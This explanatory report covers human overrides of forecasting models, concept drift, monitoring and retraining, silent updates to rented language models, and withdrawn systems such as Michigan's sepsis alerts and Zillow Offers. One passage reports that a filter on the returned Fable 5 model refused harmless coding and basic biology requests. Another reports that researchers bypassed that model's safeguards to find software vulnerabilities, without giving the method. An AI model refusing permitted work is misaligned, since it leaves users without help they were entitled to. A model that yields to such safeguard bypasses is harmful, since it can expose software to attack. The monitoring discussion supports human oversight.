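Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tried to measure what managers add to a model's forecasts. They removed the part of a manager's forecast that the model's variables could explain, treated the remainder as intuition, and checked whether it helped to predict the outcome. In all five business forecasting situations they studied, a combination of model and manager did better than either alone. R², the share of variation that a forecast explains, was on average 0.09 higher than for the better of the two, a 16% improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65.

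They also assessed a simple rule, averaging the two forecasts with equal weight. This works because the two sets of errors partly cancel. If a buyer and a model each typically miss by 10 seals, and their errors are independent and average zero, the average of their forecasts typically misses by about 7 (√(10² + 10²) / 2).

Equal weighting is less suitable after a shock. If the model's typical error triples to 30 seals, the average has a typical error of about 16, which is worse than the buyer's alone. Under the same assumptions, equal weighting beats the better forecaster only while the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. Equal weighting still limits the error for a firm that doesn't know which of the two has got worse.

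### Forecast adjustments at four companies

In most companies, planners see the model's forecast and then decide whether to change it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The retailer's planners changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

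| Adjustment | Median error, before → after | Average error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

Downward adjustments improved both median and average accuracy. The manufacturers' upward adjustments improved median accuracy but worsened the average, because a few made the forecasts much worse. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled the error. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, attributes the pattern to a general bias towards optimism.

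The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of sales but too high by any amount. Still, the planners also misjudged the direction more often when they raised a forecast. At the retailer, half of the upward adjustments should have been downward or not made at all, compared with a fifth of the downward ones. Some of these upward adjustments may not have been forecasting mistakes. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's staff often confused the demand forecast with a decision about how much stock to hold, so they may have raised forecasts to avoid running out.

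Larger adjustments were more likely to go in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Planners probably make big changes only when they have solid information, such as a confirmed promotion, and make small ones on a hunch. But banning small adjustments would not have reliably improved accuracy, because large upward changes did the most damage and many small downward ones were useful.

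Fildes and colleagues also tried the equal-weight rule. Since the planners had already seen the model's forecast, averaging it with theirs halved every adjustment. This reduced the median error of upward adjustments, from 21.7% to 18.1% at the manufacturers in data held back for testing. At the retailer, it raised the median error of downward adjustments from 19.4% to 23.2%, because planners who cut a forecast had usually cut it too little. A rule that reduces people's errors on average can therefore make their best adjustments worse.

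Similarly, *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that when economists adjusted their models' forecasts of national economies, the adjustments improved the forecasts more often than not but were too large.

### Overrides and profit

More accurate forecasts don't necessarily earn more money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured profit directly at a US car parts retailer. An algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. The retailer then followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans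 Excel?* (2021).

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The net effect was negative because most parts are for older car models, whose sales history the algorithm could use.

The buyers seem to have had a source of information about new parts. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs, so an independent retailer sells few parts for it. The dealers buy from the same manufacturers as the retailer, and in interviews the buyers said they often talked to those manufacturers. The algorithm had no access to those conversations.

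A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had a more favourable result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation. These merchants changed an input and left the calculation to the algorithm, while the buyers in the first experiment overruled the algorithm's final decision. This may explain the better result, but it is only a guess because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

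Their web appendix gives a condition for when adjustments make a forecast more accurate:

change in error variance = σ² + 2 × cov

Here σ² is the variance of the adjustments, and cov is the covariance between the adjustments and the algorithm's errors. The covariance is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low. Adjustments also add noise, so accuracy improves only if the covariance is below −σ²/2. At the spare-parts chain, σ² was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, which reduced the error variance by 1,768. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have known something useful, but their adjustments would have made the forecasts worse.

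The benefit also varied widely between products. Merchants greatly improved forecasts for new products but, on average, made almost no difference to forecasts for established ones. Kesavan and colleagues estimate that the highest-earning fifth of products accounted for 97% of the total gain in profit. Adjustments to some low-earning products reduced profit. Such a firm could keep most of the benefit and save a lot of staff time by asking people to review only its highest-earning products.

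### Other reasons for overriding

People also override models for reasons other than knowing something relevant. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, mentions distrust of a model after a large error, a wish to feel ownership of the forecast, and a wish to justify one's job.

Managers can also keep following an old rule after the company has replaced it. At the fashion chain Zara, managers used to cut prices in the end-of-season sale if stock looked likely to be left over. Zara then introduced a decision support system that recommended prices to maximise revenue, which sometimes means leaving clothes unsold. In a 2008 pilot, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

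*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined how managers responded when Zara introduced its model for recommending sale prices more widely. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%. The median recommendation was no price cut that week, while the median decision was a cut of 19.9%. Managers were more likely to deviate from the recommendations when stock would take longer to sell, as their old pricing rule would predict.

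Zara then began showing managers the revenue measure that the system was maximising, but this had no significant effect. A year later, it added each manager's own result from the previous year beside that measure, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the managers of Zara's own stores. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised experiment. If it is roughly right, showing managers a comparison figure can change the override rate by almost ten points even if the market and the pricing method stay the same.

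Overrides can also correct a permanent gap in a model. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that supermarket managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Product characteristics such as shelf space and case size explained much of this behaviour, which suggests that managers were allowing for handling work that the system didn't account for. A steady stream of such overrides doesn't mean that anything has changed, and the remedy is to add the missing handling cost to the model.

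Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a vending-machine business in which workers became more willing to follow an algorithm once it used their own forecasts. Overrides can therefore also fall because the algorithm has started using workers' forecasts, even when the market stays the same.

### Did overrides gain value when conditions changed?

The evidence that overrides become more valuable after conditions change is weaker than one might expect, given that models are often slow to reflect new conditions.

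When planners at the four companies in the forecasting study adjusted a forecast in the same direction as the latest movement in sales, the median error fell by 6.1 percentage points if sales had been rising and 12.1 if they had been falling. Adjustments against the latest movement made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the events behind the helpful adjustments had already begun to affect sales. If so, planners helped most by reacting to a change faster than the model did, rather than by predicting that a trend would reverse.

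The success with new car parts is also relevant, but concept drift presents a different problem. A firm can see from its records that a new product has little history, but old records don't show that a product has changed and that its long history is now misleading. Suppliers might warn the buyers in both situations, but the experiment tested only new products.

Studies disagree about whether people improve on models when uncertainty is high. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found in a retail field experiment that people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that selective overrides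 helped when uncertainty was high or data was limited, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders.

Perhaps the two retailers faced different sorts of uncertainty. If demand varies randomly from day to day, nobody has useful information about tomorrow, and an override adds noise. If the question is whether a supplier will go bankrupt, a buyer who has talked to the supplier's staff may know more than the model. On this view, overrides gain value after a change only if somebody has learned something about the change that the model can't use.

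The demand shock of 2020 was a good opportunity to test whether overriding models helps. *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19*, from the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder, reports research with the University of Warwick that found existing processes couldn't keep up and people had to intervene. The need to intervene doesn't show that the interventions helped. To show that, a firm would have to compare the errors of its overrides with the errors the model would have made.

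*The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) recommends this comparison. It also proposes weekly rules for removing overrides once the system has caught up, because an override stays fixed while the system's forecast keeps updating. Suppose the distributor's buyer raises the reorder point from 20 seals to 40 when deliveries slow from five days to ten. If deliveries return to normal and the model goes back to 20, the distributor will keep 20 unnecessary seals in stock until somebody deletes the override.

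These records mostly predate language-model agents, which may take over some of this work. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent revise a statistical forecast through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. Such an agent could read the promotions calendar and every supplier notice, so people would mainly add information nobody had written down, such as what the car-parts buyers learned from unrecorded conversations with suppliers.

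### What an override log can tell a monitor

A rise in overrides alone is weak evidence of drift, because nervous buyers, a new manager or a redesigned screen could also cause it. A rise in successful overrides is much better evidence. Suppose the distributor's buyers can override any of the AI's 1,000 weekly orders, and that an override corrects a wrong order but spoils a right one.

| Week | AI's wrong orders | Overrides | Successful | Harmful |
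|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Nervous buyers | 40 | 150 | 24 | 126 |
| Drift that buyers notice | 150 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Drift that buyers miss | 150 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Overrides triple in both the second and third weeks, but successful ones rise sharply only in the third. Each successful override identifies a wrong order, so 90 successes mean the AI got at least 9% of its orders wrong. At the normal error rate of 4%, a week would rarely have more than about 55 wrong orders, so something has almost certainly changed. The firm's threshold for taking the task back is 12%, so this count justifies an immediate audit but not withdrawal.

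The override log doesn't put an upper limit on the number of mistakes the AI is making. In the fourth week it looks the same as in an ordinary week, although the AI is making almost four times as many mistakes. A missing override doesn't prove that the buyer agreed with the AI, because the buyer may have been too busy to check. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a University of Salzburg summary of research on hotel pricing, reports that managers struggled to adjust prices because they received so many recommendations. Buyers may also rely on the same outdated assumptions about the market as the model. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that Zara's data can't show whether a manager who accepted a price already had it in mind or was persuaded by the system.

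An override should count as a success only if it led to a better outcome by the firm's current goals, however sure the buyer was. The firm can count overrides immediately, but it has to wait for outcomes to know which ones succeeded. It makes sense to read the buyers' notes when the count jumps, but to wait for the successes before acting. Buyers also need to keep these notes carefully. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software with a notes feature, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't use the notes to explain their past adjustments.

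The log is harder to interpret because people choose which cases to override. In the third week, the AI was wrong on 60% of the orders that buyers overrode but only 7% of the other 850. A manager who took 60% as the AI's error rate would overstate it by a factor of four. The manager would also be wrong to conclude that buyers should decide every order, because they picked the ones where they expected to do best. The real forecasting records show the same selection. At the manufacturers, the model's median error was about 20% on forecasts that planners adjusted and 13.6% on those they left alone. An audit of randomly chosen orders avoids this problem because it includes orders that nobody questioned.

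For some decisions, the firm also can't tell whether an override succeeded. It can check both the model's demand forecast and the manager's against actual sales, provided the product didn't run out. But if a manager cuts the model's price from $20 to $15, the firm can't see how many units would have sold at $20. It can address this by blocking some overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did.

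*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two large experiments at the online fashion company Zalando. Algorithms set most prices there, and category managers could override them with a larger discount, which had to be the same in every country. The first experiment covered 32,000 products and considered only overrides that the company's software predicted would do relatively badly. Blocking these overrides raised profits. The second experiment covered 650,000 products, and blocking every override reduced revenue without significantly changing profit. The overrides that the software rated highly increased profit.

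Zalando could therefore predict, to some extent, which overrides to accept. Planners may need this kind of help. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners' changes to AI forecasts. Khosrowabadi says in KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* that the key is to help planners decide when to intervene.

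But a filter like Zalando's could fail after a shock. It rates an override by comparing the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's. If demand has changed but the prediction hasn't, the filter may reject the overrides that reflect the change. At the distributor, the first buyer to hear about the flood might cancel the order for 80 seals and buy them elsewhere at a higher price. A filter still based on five-day delivery would rate that as a waste of money and send the original order.

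## Deployed systems whose conditions changed

A filter based on last year's prices eventually goes out of date, and so does the model it checks, but how soon depends heavily on the task. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to test models that predict which intensive-care patients will die. A model trained on admissions from 2008 still had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Training on admissions from 2017 instead raised the score only to 0.88.

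*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) found much faster decay in a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, which is worse than guessing. Retraining every quarter recovered most of the lost performance. Presumably the classifier decayed faster because forum users' interests change, while organ failure predicts death in much the same way every year. Because decay rates differ this much, a firm can't safely copy its retraining schedule from another industry.

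### Good rankings and bad totals

A model's performance can also decline in one respect and stay steady in another. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, from what the triage nurse recorded, whether each emergency patient would need a bed. They trained it on about 134,000 emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then ran it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023.

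The model's AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than in the training period. But its forecast of the number of beds needed each day, which was almost exact in the training data, was off by an average of 7.4 beds, and by 13 in the worst quarter.

Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose 200 patients arrive in a day and the model rates each of them four percentage points too low. The ranking is unchanged, but the hospital prepares eight beds too few. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have thought the model was still performing well. The distributor could make the same mistake with a model that still ranks seals correctly by sales but underestimates how many will sell.

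Retraining every three or six months cut the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds. Williams and colleagues found no clear difference between the two schedules, and their abstract and results disagree about which schedule produced which figure. The error kept growing even with retraining. All the measures worsened most in early 2022, when the first major wave of COVID-19 reached Western Australia.

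A similar model for children's emergency visits also became less reliable without retraining. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none. Both studies tested their models on past records, so they can't show whether better forecasts would have helped in running a hospital.

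### How much retraining restores

Retraining often recovers only part of the loss. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the original, but their scores also fell. Perhaps fraud became harder to detect, in which case fresh data would not have restored the original score.

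*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery from 2014 to 2023. The researchers updated a model only when monitoring showed that its predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes. The death model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Updating fully restored the readmission model, but for the other two it only kept predicted risks in line with the outcomes and did not restore accuracy.

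It is also unclear how much old data to keep. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the false positive rate even while AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. But a long history dilutes a sudden change. When Williams and colleagues retrained their model after the first quarter of 2022, that quarter made up only about 4% of the data. A firm that has just had a shock may need to try both approaches and compare them on cases neither version has seen.

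### When the supplier changes the model

When a firm rents a language model, the supplier causes some of the drift. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes to models by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each an address at which a company serves a particular model. Each reply included the probabilities of the most likely next words. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour but jump if someone changes the model or the software that runs it.

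Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all the changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked two hosting companies about earlier suspected changes, both declined to give details, but one said it makes changes regularly.

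The test can detect changes too small to matter to users, and it can't distinguish an improvement from a fault. It also needs the probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by searching for prompts on which a model is equally likely to produce either of two next words, so that even a tiny change to the model can make one of them more likely. This method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints, and one of these changes matched a published model swap.

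Firms also can't assume that a model is unchanged because its name is the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that the Chinese company DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months. Customers could have learned of these changes from DeepSeek's published release notes. But none of the nine providers in the study gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the provider's published safety tests.

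Five of the nine documented a way to request a fixed version. Requesting one seems worthwhile for a delegated decision, although the supplier will eventually retire it. The distributor could also run the same 200 old orders through its AI every week and check whether any answers have changed.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Doctors and nurses still decide on treatment, but the model decides by itself which patients to flag.

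The University of Michigan paused its sepsis model alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported a rise in alerts "at levels that felt untenable", according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and at hospitals in three other health systems.

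| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Even a model that was working exactly as before could have produced these figures. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy patients, and the patients who replaced them were often critically ill. Suppose the model raises an alert for 2% of mildly ill patients and 30% of severely ill ones. With 7,500 mild and 2,700 severe cases, it raises about 960 alerts a day. With 2,200 mild and 4,400 severe cases, it raises about 1,360, although the alert rate for each group is the same.

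Finlayson and colleagues gave a different explanation a few months earlier. They wrote that the alerts were spurious because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a form of concept drift. On their account, a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant COVID-19. They knew the case well, since one of them chaired the committee that switched off the alerts. But the 24-hospital study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show how much of the increase came from false alerts and how much from sicker patients.

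The pause could have been right under either explanation, because even an accurate alert can stop being useful if staff have no time to act on it or no suitable response. A nurse can respond to only so many alerts, and Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis and that these may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

A simple chart of daily alerts might also have led the hospitals to ask questions a week or more before Michigan's pause. Across all 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case, then rose to 11% one week after it, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. These figures are pooled, so Michigan's own may have differed.

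### The alerts return

Michigan later turned the alerts back on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it used version 1 for live alerts until it adopted version 2. Michigan's data for version 2 begin in November 2024.

The study covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Michigan had the lowest figure for version 2, with 87 of every 100 flagged patients not having sepsis.

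The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss many patients, even before conditions changed.

Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that had paused the system in 2020 could no longer easily pause it for a test.

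Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, did run version 2 of the sepsis prediction model silently before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found no drift over a period of less than six months. But three standard definitions of sepsis identified 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases among the same patients, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. If a hospital changed its definition, its model could immediately appear to improve or decline.

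### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from what people searched for. Its estimates took about a day, while the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), based on visits to doctors, took one to two weeks. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg and colleagues describe testing 50 million search terms against past CDC figures and keeping the 45 that together matched those figures best.

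In spring 2009, Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu, which arrived outside the usual season. Google then revised the model and expanded it to about 160 search terms. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues suggest two causes. With millions of search terms and only about a thousand data points, some terms matched past flu seasons by coincidence or because they were popular in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could change what people searched for even if their health did not change. Google may therefore have caused some of the drift. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because Google never published the full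 list of terms.

Lazer and colleagues found that a much simpler method, projecting current flu levels from two-week-old CDC figures, was more accurate than Google's system. The average error on their measure was 0.486 for Google's system, 0.311 for the CDC projection and 0.232 for the two combined, so the searches did contain useful information.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues used a rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the most recent share available. Over the life of Google Flu Trends, this rule had roughly half the average error of Google's system.

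The rule adjusts to a sudden change as soon as a new figure arrives, like a buyer who copies the latest delivery time. Google's system was not corrected with the latest CDC figures, so it could overestimate for months. But the rule would help a lender little, because loan outcomes arrive too late.

The comparison was possible only because the CDC kept collecting doctors' reports. If health officials had trusted the search-based estimates enough to stop, they would have lost both the evidence that the estimates were wrong and the data to use in their place.

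### Zillow's home-buying business

The property company Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through its Zillow Offers business. It used algorithms to help forecast what a home would sell for in a few months, made the owner an offer, carried out repairs and resold the home. In autumn 2021 it closed the business and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

In October 2021, Zillow paused new home purchases and blamed a backlog of repairs and a shortage of workers. About two weeks later, in its third-quarter results published on November 2, it wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that expanding the business would make Zillow's earnings too volatile.

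The Zillow case may be an example of concept drift, as commentators often say, with an algorithm trained on a booming market failing to detect that growth was slowing. This is an inference, because Zillow has not published the forecasts, offers and sale prices needed to test it, and there are at least two other explanations.

One explanation for Zillow's loss is that managers chose to pay more for homes. In *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had raised its offers so that it could buy homes faster and catch up with a competitor. If so, some of the loss came from a change in goals rather than from the forecasts.

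The other problem is that sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of Zillow's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners accept 80% of the high offers and 40% of the low ones, Zillow overpays by an average of about $6,700 per home it buys, even though its offers are right on average. The problem gets worse when the market cools, because owners who know their area may notice the change before the model's forecasts reflect it.

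A sudden rise in accepted offers may be a warning sign that the offers have become too generous. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the second. Overly generous offers could explain that increase, but so could a deliberate decision to buy faster.

Zillow could not simply give the decision back to people. It already owned thousands of homes, and human buyers would also struggle to forecast prices, which was the difficulty Barton complained about. Zillow's competitor Opendoor kept buying homes and lost heavily when the market turned in 2022, which suggests the difficulty was not unique to Zillow's algorithm.

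### Cancelled public systems

Governments cancel automated systems too, but drift is seldom the stated reason. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Redden, Brand and colleagues, identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Most of these decisions had more than one cause. In about half the cases, the agency doubted that the system was effective. Protests by civil society groups, critical media investigations and legal action were the next most common factors.

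*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, analysed 40 cases in which public and private organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. Campaigns against the algorithms typically began when someone discovered a harm, then moved on to diagnosis, publicity and finally negotiation with the organisation.

Neither study counts drift as a separate cause, so neither shows how often it was the reason. Some of the systems that agencies found ineffective may once have worked, but others were wrong from the start, as Australia's Robodebt scheme was. From 2016 the scheme looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The government could then demand repayment of benefits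 the person had correctly claimed while out of work.

People complained within months, but the government kept relying on income averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had ignored or hidden warnings that the method was unlawful. No drift test could have detected this error, because the government had delegated the decision to a procedure that was never valid for people with irregular earnings.

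### When someone else switches the model off

An organisation can also lose access to a system that is working well. The AI company Anthropic released two closely related language models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

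Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, called the order "standardless". The dispute had nothing to do with how well the model did its users' work, so users could not have seen it coming by monitoring their own results.

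Accounts of how users coped are scattered. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that sessions already running failed, while new requests fell back automatically. Other software stopped working. A developer's guide, *Claude Fable 5 Went Offline in 72 Hours*, warned that programs calling the models directly would get errors no matter how often they retried. It advised developers to search their code for the models' names and replace them with Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect.

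That was probably about as easy as a forced withdrawal can be. The models had been available for only three days, so few firms could have reorganised their work around them, and many could return to what they had used the week before. A firm that had relied on Fable 5 for a year might have found that its instructions worked poorly with an older model, or that nobody remembered how to do the work without Fable 5. The usual fallback was also an Anthropic model, so an order against all of the company's models would have removed it too.

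The models came back in stages. On June 26 the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 returned on July 1, almost three weeks after the order, with a stricter filter that sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would block harmless coding requests more often. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model performed worse and refused basic biology questions. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July, even though the name was the same.

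The episode may also affect what firms choose to delegate. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes a technology industry source who expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI. For those customers, depending on a model now carries the risk that a government will withdraw it.

### Who noticed, and how soon

| System | Who raised the alarm | Signal | Time until withdrawal | Fallback | Restored? |
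|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic alerts at Michigan | Nurses | Too many alerts | 3–4 weeks after first COVID-19 patient | Clinicians without alerts | Yes, by 2024 |
| Google Flu Trends | Outside observers | Official flu figures | About 4 years after overestimates began | Official figures | No |
| Zillow Offers | The company | Homes worth less than it paid | A few months | None; it left the business | No |
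| Robodebt | People who received false debts | Disputed debts, then a court case | About 3 years | Further proof of income | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers, then the government | A way around its safeguards | 3 days after release | Older models | Yes, with a stricter filter |

How quickly each system was stopped seems to have depended more on whether the people who noticed the problem could get the system stopped than on how obvious the problem was. Michigan's nurses could report to a hospital that had a committee for such decisions. People who received false Robodebt claims could see the error in their own pay slips, but they needed a court to force the government to act. Flu Trends could run for years partly because health officials still had the CDC's figures, so an error did less harm. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest the distributor should decide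 in advance who may suspend its AI and make sure warehouse staff can reach that person.

Public accounts of these cases don't describe a statistical drift test alerting anyone to the problem. That is poor evidence against such tests, because their successes attract little attention. If a monitor detects drift and an engineer retrains the model the same week, there are no angry customers and probably no article.

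Some failures go unreported too. Alerts rose at many of the 24 hospitals in the sepsis study, but the published accounts describe only Michigan's decision to pause them. The others may have adjusted their thresholds, or their nurses may have learned to ignore the alerts. Famous cases therefore can't show how often delegated systems fail after a change, or how often organisations catch the problem in time. To find out, researchers would need to follow a group of systems from the day they go into use, and record repairs and false alarms as carefully as serious failures.

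## What laws and regulators require on monitoring and withdrawal

Whether an organisation must monitor an AI system, or stop using it when it gets worse, depends on the industry and the country. Most organisations have no legal duty to set up a committee like the one at the University of Michigan that could switch off sepsis alerts. The distributor has almost no duty to monitor or withdraw its system, because a bad order for pump seals mostly harms its own profits. Regulators pay more attention to medical devices, banks' models and the uses of AI that the European Union classes as high-risk.

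The people who wrote these rules had to deal with questions that the distributor also faces: what should trigger withdrawal, who can order it, whether a fallback must exist, and what has to happen before the system returns. It also matters whether a rule covers a change in the problem, such as the flood, or only a fault in the system. A rule shows what officials or lawmakers could agree to require, but it isn't evidence that the requirement works.

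### Approving medical updates in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a medical device before selling it, and often again before changing it significantly. This is slow for a model that needs frequent retraining, but a predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get particular changes authorised in advance. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, according to the law firm Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). As Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

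Suppose a device catches 90% of pneumonia cases on chest X-rays. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every year and release the new version if it catches at least 90% of cases in a fresh test, with no more false alarms than before. Hospitals would then get the update without the manufacturer filing a new application with the FDA.

Now suppose the patients change, so that the old version catches only 80% of current cases and the retrained one catches 88%. The retrained version fails the test, so hospitals keep using the worse one. A plan that compared both versions on the same recent cases would avoid this. But a plan only permits the manufacturer to update a device, without requiring anyone to switch off a version that has deteriorated.

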